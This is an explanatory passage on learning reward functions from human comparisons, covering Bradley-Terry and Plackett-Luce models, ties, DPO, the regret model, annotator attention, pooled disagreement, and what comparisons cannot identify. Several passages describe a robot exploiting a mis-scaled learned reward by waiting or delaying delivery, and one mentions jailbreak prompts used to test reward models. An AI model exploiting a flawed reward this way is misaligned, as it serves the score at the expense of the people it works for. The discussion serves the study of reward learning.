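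Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They also asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. Developers of language models use the same loss. They often build the reward model from the language model itself, adding a final layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

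### Rankings and best-and-worst choices

An annotator who looks at several items can say more than which one is best. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For the ranking A, B, C this gives

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + e¹) × e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹) = 0.73 × 0.98 = 0.71

With two items, ranking takes a single choice, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies the ranking model to people's rankings of several responses to a prompt, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies it to an AI model's rankings of segments of a simulated robot's behaviour.

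A developer can also split a ranking into pairs and use the ordinary comparison loss, but *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* notes that this discards the ranking's joint structure. For example, if three runs are equally good, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. The comparison loss treats the three pairs in a ranking as separate coin tosses, so it gives each ranking a probability of only 1/8. The six rankings then add up to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 goes to circular answers (such as A over B, B over C, C over A), which no ranking can contain.

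A ranking of four items implies six pairwise comparisons, but they are not all independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons with no item in common are independent. Four items can be split into only two such pairs. Treating all six comparisons as independent makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

Ranking many items is tedious, so some surveys ask only for the best and the worst. Suppose the staff also see run D, in which the robot delivers in five minutes without a bump, for a return of 3. If they call A the best and C the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and D beat C. This determines five of the six pairs, all but B against D. In general, picking the best and worst of K items determines 2K − 3 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is seven of ten for five items.

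The likelihood of a best-and-worst answer depends on how people arrive at it. One model, called MaxDiff, assumes that they consider every possible pair and report the one with the biggest difference, so the probability of "best i, worst j" is proportional to e^(u_i − u_j). Among the twelve possible answers, "best A, worst C" then has probability 0.62. Another approach adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the two full rankings that fit the answer, A-B-D-C and A-D-B-C, and also gives 0.62 here. A best-and-worst answer identifies both the top and bottom items, while a plain "best of four" answer would settle only three pairs and leave the order of the other three items unknown.

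### Ties and strength of preference

Thurstone's law applies when the annotator has to choose, and so does the Bradley-Terry formula. The "equal" labels of Christiano and colleagues work around this, since their model assigns no probability to a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, an annotator reports a tie when the difference between the two impressions is below some threshold t. The probability of "A is better" becomes logistic(u_A − u_B − t), the probability of "B is better" becomes logistic(u_B − u_A − t), and a tie gets the rest. If t is 1, the three pairs come out like this:

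| | Gap | First is better | Tie | Second is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| **B and C** | 4 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **A and C** | 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

A tie is therefore evidence that the gap is small. But among people who do choose, the threshold raises the odds of A over B to 4.2 to 1, from 2.7 to 1 without ties. Davidson's model avoids this by treating "tie" as a third option with a weight proportional to √(e^(u_A) × e^(u_B)), which keeps the odds at 2.7 to 1, in line with Luce's axiom. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties improves reward learning, but leaves to future work data sets in which people label the ties themselves.

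The Rao-Kupper model is an ordered logit with two cut points, at −1 and 1, on the gap between two items. Afsharrad and colleagues model graded comparisons by adding more cut points, which allows answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Suppose "much better" means a perceived gap of more than 3. Someone gives that answer with probability 0.88 if the true gap is 5 and 0.12 if it is 1, so a single "much better" favours the larger gap by a factor of about 7. Choosing the better item without grading it has probability 0.99 if the gap is 5 and 0.73 if it is 1, which favours the larger gap by a factor of only 1.4.

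Developers of language models have mostly used simpler adjustments. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the predicted gap before computing the loss. The margin ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". The developers of the HelpSteer2 data set instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a version that takes the strength of the preference from absolute labels: the loss counts ten times if one response is good and the other bad, three times if they are one level apart, and once if they are on the same level.

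A margin raises the gap in reward needed for a low loss, while a multiplier gives the pair more weight in training. If all the judgments of a pair have the same stated strength, the multiplier doesn't change which gap fits them best. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the example of a pair that the annotator calls "much better" and for which the model predicts a gap of 1 in the right direction. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the multiplied loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The paper objects that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from it. The margin loss always pushes that pair's own gap wider, but the update could worsen predictions for other pairs, which depend on the same network weights. Afsharrad and colleagues make a more basic objection to both methods, that nobody has said what human behaviour would justify the particular margins and multipliers.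 Their own method learns the cut points from the data.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people use a slider to show how strongly they prefer one of two robot trajectories. The slider runs from −1 (strongly prefer one) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward between the trajectories until it reaches either end. The model then adds Gaussian noise and rounds to the nearest mark on the slider. If the only marks are at the ends and in the middle, people can only choose one trajectory or report a tie.

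Suppose an office worker's slider reaches its end at a gap of 10. Ignoring noise, they set it to 0.1 for A over B and 0.5 for A over C. The robot isn't given the 10, but it can infer that the second gap is five times the first. A and B differ by one minute and A and C by one bump, so a bump is as bad as five minutes. Two plain choices would have shown only that minutes and bumps are both bad. If the slider had reached its end at a gap of 4, the worker would have set it to 0.25 and 1, and the robot could have inferred only that a bump is at least as bad as four minutes.

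A plain choice gives the learner an inequality, while a slider position between the ends gives it an equation. Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions and without noise, slider answers never lead to a larger worst-case error than choices. Real users' answers are noisy, so the researchers also ran user studies.

Researchers can also estimate the strength of a preference without asking for it. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. It ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits the Plackett-Luce model to that ranking, using each comparison's predicted reward gap in place of an item's utility. An artificial entry with a gap of zero always comes last, so the reward model is also penalized for predicting that the rejected item was better.

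### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model can learn from the Bradley-Terry likelihood without a separate reward model. In the usual method, the language model trains to maximize the learned reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this training. The best possible model under that objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

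r = β log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is impractical to compute, but the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels in the difference r_chosen − r_rejected. This leaves the ordinary comparison loss, with β times the log ratio of the probabilities as the reward. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. For example, if β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied gap in reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 0.53. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form of the reward can express any pattern of choices that a separate reward model could. *A Survey of Direct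 Preference Optimization* (2025) names simplicity as a main attraction, since the method also needs no reinforcement learning. The same substitution works in the Plackett-Luce model for rankings, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the method to pairs that annotators call equal.

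## What do comparison models assume about how people choose?

The Bradley-Terry formula turns two utilities into a probability of choice, but it doesn't determine the utilities themselves. Reward learners usually assume that the utility of a segment is the sum of its rewards, that each item has a single utility, that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between two utilities, and that all annotators share the same utilities. People violate each of these assumptions to some extent, which is sometimes harmless but can cause the learned reward function to rank a worse item above a better one.

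### Sum of rewards or distance from the best behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot is four minutes away from the recipient, and someone compares two two-minute clips. In the first clip the robot drives towards the recipient, and in the second it drives away. Neither clip shows a delivery or a bump, so both have a return of −2. The usual model therefore predicts an even split, but almost anyone would pick the first clip.

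Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the return of a segment its partial return. They propose that people compare regret instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible:

regret = sum over all steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Here V\*(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from then on, and Q\*(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. If actions have no random effects, the sum simplifies to

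regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but puts regret in place of return, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

At the start of both clips, the robot can still earn 8 − 4 = 4 points. The first clip ends two minutes from the recipient, where V\* is 6, so its regret is 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0. The second ends six minutes away, where V\* is 2, so its regret is 4 − (−2 + 2) = 4. The regret model predicts that people pick the first clip with probability logistic(4), or 0.98. For complete runs from the same starting point, such as A, B and C, nothing is left to earn at the end, so the two models make the same predictions.

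Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned to steer a delivery van through a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

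The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for a typical answer. Regret therefore describes people's choices better than partial return does, but neither model predicts single answers well. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people favoured the segment that improved the van's position more.

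The regret model also needed less data. With fewer than about 100 answers, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. But the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to improve the partial return model, and without that batch it did worse than driving at random.

How researchers ask also affects what people compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) displayed either partial return or regret alongside each segment, and people's choices moved towards the quantity they saw. Training people to calculate one of the two had the same effect. When trained participants then judged a different game, the effect of partial return training persisted but the effect of regret training did not, perhaps because calculating regret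 was harder and had tired them out.

Answers that fit the model better don't necessarily produce a better reward function, though. People trained in partial return gave answers that matched the partial-return model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) shows that if people compare regret while the learner assumes they compare partial return, it learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward function. The optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed. For the robot four minutes from the recipient, a minute of driving towards them has an advantage of 0, a minute of waiting −1, and a minute of driving away −2.

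This mistake can be harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards still does best by always taking the best action. In simulations, the agent learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, because each advantage already includes the action's later consequences.

Errors in the learned numbers cause trouble. Adding the same amount to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the learner can't tell from the data that the best action should get 0. If all its numbers are 1.5 too high, waiting earns 0.5 a minute, and the robot can collect that forever by never delivering the parcel. If the numbers are too low, an agent that should keep working will try to stop.

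Knox and colleagues compared agents that summed the learned numbers with agents that took the action with the highest number. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent did better from whether the task had a natural end and whether the agent could gain reward by moving in a loop. A partial remedy is to extend the clips with steps after the end of a run and fix the reward for those steps at zero, which gives the reward scale a fixed point.

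This problem mostly doesn't affect language models, because developers usually train them to maximize the score of the next response, which is the right way to use an advantage. It would matter if a developer wanted to add up the learned rewards over a long conversation.

### What the annotator believes will happen next

Regret depends on what the best behaviour really is, so a learner that assumes regret also assumes that the annotator knows this. Suppose the staff prefer clips in which the robot heads for the lift at the end of the corridor because they think the lift is working, but the robot's data show that it is out of order. A learner that assumes regret can't attribute the preference to the staff's mistake, so it may infer that they want the robot near the lift for its own sake.

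Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving one side of a grid will reappear on the other. They propose that people compare partial trajectories by their bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(end), the person's estimate of the return that will follow. The learner fits the reward function and V together, so the false belief ends up in V rather than in the reward function.

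They prove that this works if some reward function describes what the person wants in the long run, and if the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. Under these two axioms, any reward function and V that together reproduce all of the person's preferences between segments contain the right long-run goals. The model also works if people compare partial returns, since V can then be zero. But the theorem assumes noiseless preferences between all possible segments, and a limited number of noisy answers may not separate goals from beliefs as cleanly.

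Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object to regret on similar grounds in *SP3O*. They argue that people may not know the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions), and without it cannot estimate how far a segment falls short. In their model, people instead imagine the agent continuing to act as it has, and add the return they expect from that.

| Model | Score of a segment | What the annotator has to know |
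|---|---|---|
| **Partial return** | Sum of its rewards | Nothing beyond the segment |
| **Regret** | Shortfall from the best behaviour, with the sign reversed | The best behaviour and its consequences |
| **Bootstrapped return** | Sum of its rewards plus the annotator's estimate of the future | Nothing more, since the estimate may be wrong |
| **Future of the watched agent** | Sum of its rewards plus what this agent will go on to earn | Roughly how this agent will continue |

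The objection is reasonable, and Knox and colleagues had already conceded that their assumption will fail more often when annotators lack expertise. Regret still fitted better than partial return in a grid they had designed so that people would struggle to find the best route from most positions. That doesn't show that regret would fit better than the other two models in the table. The experiments of Assmus and colleagues don't settle this either, because they compare training algorithms in simulated robotics and language-model tuning, not accounts of how people choose.

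Luck also affects these models differently. If a robot takes a risky shortcut and happens to succeed, the bad decision still lowers the clip's score under the regret model, while a person who looks at outcomes may prefer that clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

### One number per item

If every item has one utility, preferences cannot form a cycle. Bradley-Terry also requires the log-odds to add up. For example, if the log-odds of run A over run B are 1 and those of B over C are 4, then those of A over C must be 5. Xing (2026) states in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a set of utilities can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero.

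A simple habit can break this rule. Suppose the staff choose the faster of two runs, unless the times are within a minute of each other, in which case they choose the smoother one. Run P takes two minutes and is jerky, Q takes three and is smoother, and R takes four and is smoothest. The staff pick Q over P and R over Q, but P over R. If they follow the habit 80% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit treats it as noise, giving all three runs the same utility and predicting an even split for every pair.

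In this example, the feature that decides the choice depends on what the run is compared with. A third option can also affect choices when annotators pick from larger sets. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time, and are then offered A, an exact copy of A, and B. They would presumably still pick B 27% of the time and split the rest between the copies. But the Plackett-Luce model predicts that B's share will drop to 16%. Fitting that model to the three-way choices would therefore place B only 0.3 points below A, when the true gap is 1. This could matter for language models, which often produce several nearly identical responses to a prompt.

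Xing looked for circular preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 contests and dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing then split the log-odds of one model beating another into the part that a single number per model can explain and a cyclic remainder.

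The cyclic remainder made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some of this is chance, since a limited number of votes will produce cycles even if the true probabilities have none. Xing estimated how much by simulating 2,000 data sets from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them would be expected to reach 4.2%. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where responses may take more effort to judge.

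This is fairly good evidence that no single set of scores can reproduce the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. After correction for noise, it is about 0.0013 bits per vote, and a vote carries at most one bit. The evidence also doesn't show that any individual has circular preferences. If three people rank the runs P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, each is consistent, but together they prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P by two votes to one. The Arena votes combine many people and many prompts, and Xing acknowledges that this alone can create cycles.

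*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) nevertheless calls it a critical limitation that Bradley-Terry fails to capture diverse and possibly circular preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes one alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which does without utilities and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For P, Q and R, that policy chooses each of the three runs a third of the time.

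### Differences that are hard to see

Under Bradley-Terry, a near-even split means that two items are nearly equal. Xing points out that it may also mean that people missed the difference. A language model's response can be fluent but subtly misleading, and an annotator with two minutes to spare may not notice. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and models both with

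log-odds of choosing 1 over 2 = η + β × (true gap)

The attention multiplier β and the default tendency η, such as a tendency to pick the first response or the longer one, can both differ from pair to pair. The true gap is the one the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. The formula is loosely based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how much effort to put into gathering information before they choose.

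Run C has a bump, which makes it 5 points worse than run A. If the bump happens at the edge of the picture and β is only 0.1, the log-odds of picking A fall to 0.5 and people pick A 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry learner trained only on such clips will estimate the penalty for a bump as half a point.

Equal inattention does less harm. If β is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies, all the gaps shrink by the same factor, and the ranking stays correct. If attention varies, the ranking can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three items, here called X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between Y and Z is easy to see, but X's merits are subtle:

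| | Attention β | Log-odds | Better item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X and Y** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| **X and Z** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| **Y and Z** | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average share of wins if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 88% prefer Y to Z. X wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while Y wins 64%, the average of 40% against X and 88% against Z. The fitted reward function therefore ranks Y above X, though most people prefer X to Y.

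The cycle test would detect this case, because the log-odds don't add up, but it would miss a default tendency that works like an extra utility. If people consistently favor long responses, a Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly, and the learned reward will include that bias toward length. Xing also proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward from attention and defaults. For any set of rewards, some pattern of defaults would produce the same choices.

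Attention, represented by β, also affects how many answers a learner needs. When the signal is weak, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two items is better is roughly proportional to 1/(β × gap)², so a tenth of the attention means about a hundred times as many answers. A developer whose annotators are paying little attention would probably do better to give them more time, or tools for checking facts, than to hire more annotators.

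### Careful and careless annotators

Attention can vary between people as well as between pairs. Many models include a rationality parameter, also written β, which multiplies the utility gap:

P(A over B) = logistic(β × (u_A − u_B))

An annotator with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better item. With a single annotator, the learner can set β to 1, because doubling β and halving all the rewards gives the same choice probabilities. Setting β to 1 for everyone no longer works when several people with different values of β judge the same runs.

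Suppose half of the staff have a β of 1 and the other half have a β of 0.2. When they compare A with B, a gap of one minute, the careful half pick A 73% of the time and the careless half 55%. The average is 64%, from which the learner infers a gap of 0.58. When they compare A with C, a gap of one bump, the two halves pick A 99% and 73% of the time. The average is 86%, from which the learner infers a gap of 1.83. It therefore concludes that a bump is as bad as 3.2 minutes, although both halves think it is as bad as five.

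The learner could estimate a separate β for each annotator, as long as it knows who gave which answer. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, develops algorithms that model each rater's competence this way and reports that they substantially reduce the reward an agent loses while learning. But a separate β for each person doesn't help with the bump at the edge of the picture, because careful annotators may miss it too.

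### Pooling people who disagree

Annotators may also want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The developer asks users, 80% of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families.

Suppose the information about the grant lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 point, because it wastes a little of their time, and raises each low-income student's utility by 10 points. Including it changes average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But if all students vote for what suits them, 80% vote against it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives including the information a utility of −1.4 relative to leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

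No method could fix this using the votes alone. If the information were worth only 2 points to low-income students, the votes would be the same, but the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that a least-squares fit to people's utilities does converge to the average. Ratings therefore have an advantage in principle, provided everyone reports their utilities on the same scale.

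With more than two items, ranking by average share of wins corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can pick a different winner from majority rule. Suppose 60% of the staff rank the runs A-B-C, and the other 40% rank them B-C-A because A passes their desks. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 70%, so B comes first although most of the staff prefer A. If C were not in the data, A would come first.

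The result also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Noisy choices can reveal something about how much people care, since someone with a lot at stake rarely picks the wrong option, but this may not be enough to change the result. In the grant example, Bradley-Terry noise raises the vote for the information from 20% to 42%, still short of a majority. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the general case. They give each user a separate Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone, and ask how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility.

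If each user answers only one question, every method provably does badly for some populations. With a β of 5, the best option can be worth about 2.5 times as much to the average user as the option the method chooses. For large β, Nash learning's worst case is close to the best any method can achieve. The usual method's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it grows exponentially with β if the language model also has to stay close to a reference model. These bounds are for the least favourable population, so they don't measure how much utility is lost with real annotators.

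Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect in real data, which Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices, and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained on the helpfulness choices for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

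They address this by learning a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, and a cautious developer can score the response by the lower end of that distribution. For one version of the method, scoring this way reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy in picking the more helpful response fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

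### When a wrong model still ranks correctly

A model can be wrong about how people choose and still put the items in the right order. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the order will be right as long as better items win a larger share of their comparisons on average. This is guaranteed if, for any two items, the better one beats the other more than half the time and beats each remaining item at least as often as the other does.

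This condition allows many kinds of error. The noise can follow a bell curve or some other shape, and people can be more careless than the model assumes. For example, under Thurstone's model with the same spread of noise for every item, A beats C at least as often as B beats C, so a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks the three runs correctly. Items X, Y and Z violate the condition because X is better than Y but beats Z only 60% of the time, while Y beats Z 88% of the time.

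Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people disagree, the fitted model ranks items by average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent across items and follow the same distribution for every item, and if small differences between these departures are possible. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions, but disagreement about the Pell Grant does not, because one group has far more at stake in that item than in others.

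These results assume that the reward model can give each item any score, and that annotators see all pairs equally often. A neural network has to generalize from a small sample of pairs, so it may do worse. A correct ranking is not always enough either. The staff with mixed levels of care rank A, B and C correctly, but a robot that learns from their pooled choices will not take a four-minute detour to avoid bumping into somebody, even though every one of them would want it to.

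## What about a reward function can each form of feedback reveal?

Two different reward functions can predict exactly the same answers. Unlimited answers would remove the errors that come from small samples, but they still couldn't show which function is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether this matters. The data are good enough for an intended use if all the reward functions that fit unlimited data lead to the same result in that use.

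### Order, gaps and level

A reward function contains information about the order of items, about the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and about their level, which is whether each item is better or worse than some zero point. For the delivery robot, zero could be the value of leaving it at its dock. Runs A, B and C have returns of 6, 5 and 1, so all of them were worth making. The table changes these returns in several ways without changing their order:

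| | A | B | C | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True returns** | 6 | 5 | 1 | |
| **Doubled** | 12 | 10 | 2 | Only the unit |
| **Lowered by 10** | −4 | −5 | −9 | The level |
| **Squeezed** | 6 | 5 | 4 | The gaps |

Doubling all rewards never changes the best behaviour, so the unit can be arbitrary. Lowering the returns by 10 makes every run score worse than leaving the robot at its dock. Squeezing the returns makes a bump count as much as two minutes of delay, when it should count as much as five. Any row of the table is enough to sort recorded runs from best to worst. Deciding whether the robot should take a detour also requires the right gaps between returns, and deciding whether to use the robot at all requires the right level.

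### A constant that comparisons cannot detect

Suppose two clips are both n steps long, and someone adds a constant c to the reward for every step. As Knox and colleagues show, each return rises by c × n, which cancels out of the comparison:

(return₁ + c × n) − (return₂ + c × n) = return₁ − return₂

The probability of each choice therefore stays the same under Bradley-Terry or any other model based on differences in return. For this reason, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantees in terms of choice probabilities, not rewards.

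The robot loses 1 point a minute and gets 8 for a delivery. A two-minute clip that ends in a delivery has a return of 6, and a two-minute clip of plain driving has a return of −2. Adding 2 to every minute gives 10 and 2, and the gap is still 8. But the constant matters a great deal to a robot that can choose when to deliver:

| | Deliver after 2 minutes | Deliver after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward function** | 6 | −52 |
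| **2 added to every minute** | 10 | 68 |

With the constant, the robot earns 1 point for every minute it stays out, so it delays the delivery as long as it can. A constant of −1 instead lowers the return of a six-minute delivery from 2 to −4, so a robot that can stay at its dock for 0 points won't make the delivery.

The constant is harmless if every run lasts equally long, since it then adds the same amount whatever the robot does. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often give their tasks a fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

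In other tasks, extending clips with zero-reward steps after the end of a run can identify the constant. Suppose one clip shows a delivery in the first minute, followed by a zero-reward minute after the run has ended, while another shows a delivery in the second minute. The true returns are 7 and 6. Adding the constant of 2 for each minute the robot is working changes them to 9 and 10, which predicts that people prefer the slower delivery. People's actual choices can therefore rule out the constant. Knox and colleagues found that without these added steps, the usual model performed catastrophically in grid worlds where runs could end early, with both simulated and human preferences.

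All of this assumes that people compare returns. If they compare regret, the constant does affect their choices, because it changes which behaviour is best. With 2 added to every minute, staying out all day would be ideal, so driving away from the recipient would no longer count as a mistake. People who still prefer the robot to drive towards the recipient therefore rule out that reward function. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. What comparisons can reveal thus depends partly on how people choose, which developers rarely know for certain.

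### When both options are bad

Suppose in run E the robot delivers in two minutes but bumps into two people, and in run F it bumps into three. Their returns are −4 and −9. People pick E over F 99% of the time, just as they pick A over C, because the gap is 5 in both cases. Their answers don't show that A and C were worth making and that E and F were not. A "tie" option doesn't help either because, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* notes, an annotator can call two poor behaviours equal but cannot express that both are poor.

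An annotator who judges runs one at a time can disapprove of both runs in a pair. But each judgment only shows whether a run is above or below the annotator's own standard. If every return and the approval cutoff rose by 10, the annotator would give the same approvals. For a return of zero to be meaningful, the annotator must judge runs against a stated standard, for example by answering "Would it have been better to leave the robot at its dock?"

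When A, B and C are all good and the staff approve of each without hesitation, their approvals don't reveal how the three rank. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives a mathematical example where a learner tries to locate the centre of a bell curve from random samples. The reward is highest at the centre but positive everywhere, so every sample passes and the pass/fail labels add no information. Comparisons reveal which of two samples is better, and therefore closer to the centre, so the learner can locate the centre quickly.

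Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, combine the two kinds of question by letting annotators reject all the options. Their model treats rejection as an extra item with a reward of 0, so

P(choose i) = e^(r_i) / (1 + sum of e^(r_j) over all the options)

The probability of rejecting both runs is 0.98 for E and F but 0.002 for A and C, although the gap between the runs is the same in each pair. This works only if the rejections stay in the data. Throwing away half of them would add log 2, or about 0.7, to every learned reward. Rho and Lee point out that the HelpSteer2 annotators could mark both responses as invalid, but the developers dropped those samples before training.

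In this model, a reward of 0 marks the lowest quality that annotators will accept for a given prompt. They are probably stricter about factual questions than creative ones, so the same reward of 0 can mean different quality on different prompts.

The level of reward matters when a language model writes several responses and a reward model picks the best one, because all the responses may be bad. Rho and Lee tested this with a small model that wrote film reviews, using a sentiment classifier with added noise in place of annotators. Over 1,000 prompts, the reward model selected an unacceptable response and scored it as acceptable 104 times with one response per prompt and 210 times with 32. They then raised the threshold for acceptance and checked after each batch of 16 responses whether any met it. This reduced the errors to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

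The rise to 210 happened because the highest of 32 noisy scores is often an overestimate. Missing information about the level wasn't the cause, since this reward model had learned from rejections too. The experiment does show that a developer with a known zero can set a threshold above it and refuse to answer when nothing passes. With a reward model trained only on plain comparisons, the developer would have no guidance on where to put that threshold.

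### Gambles and the size of gaps

Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show why an agent can't always choose the best action from the order of outcomes alone. The agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11, so the agent should take it, but −0.5 if the win is worth 9, so the agent should play safe. In both cases, someone who compares the three outcomes without error will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. The agent therefore can't learn which action to take from these comparisons, however many it gets.

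Comparisons can reveal gaps if the options are themselves gambles. Suppose the staff choose between run B for certain and a lottery that gives run A with probability p and run C otherwise. The two are equally good when

6 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 5

which makes p equal to 0.8. If the staff switch to the lottery once p passes 0.8, the gap between B and C must be four times the gap between A and B. Knox and colleagues trace this idea to the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which preferences between outcomes give an ordinal utility and preferences between lotteries give a cardinal one. *ResponseRank* mentions another route: under reasonable assumptions, ranking the comparisons themselves from strongest to weakest preference also determines the gaps, up to the choice of unit. Neither method fixes the level.

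### Choosing between language models

Language models involve trade-offs even when there is no gamble, because training can improve the response to one prompt while making another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer who wants the best model that training can produce, and who has error-free answers about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's favourite model from such answers, however many there are. The proof needs only two prompts:

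1. Two models are available. One gives the better response to a medical question, and the other gives the better response to a request for a poem.
2. Two developers agree on both of those judgements. But one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second.
3. Both developers give the same answer to every comparison, so the algorithm receives the same data and picks the same model for both.
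4. One of them gets the wrong model.

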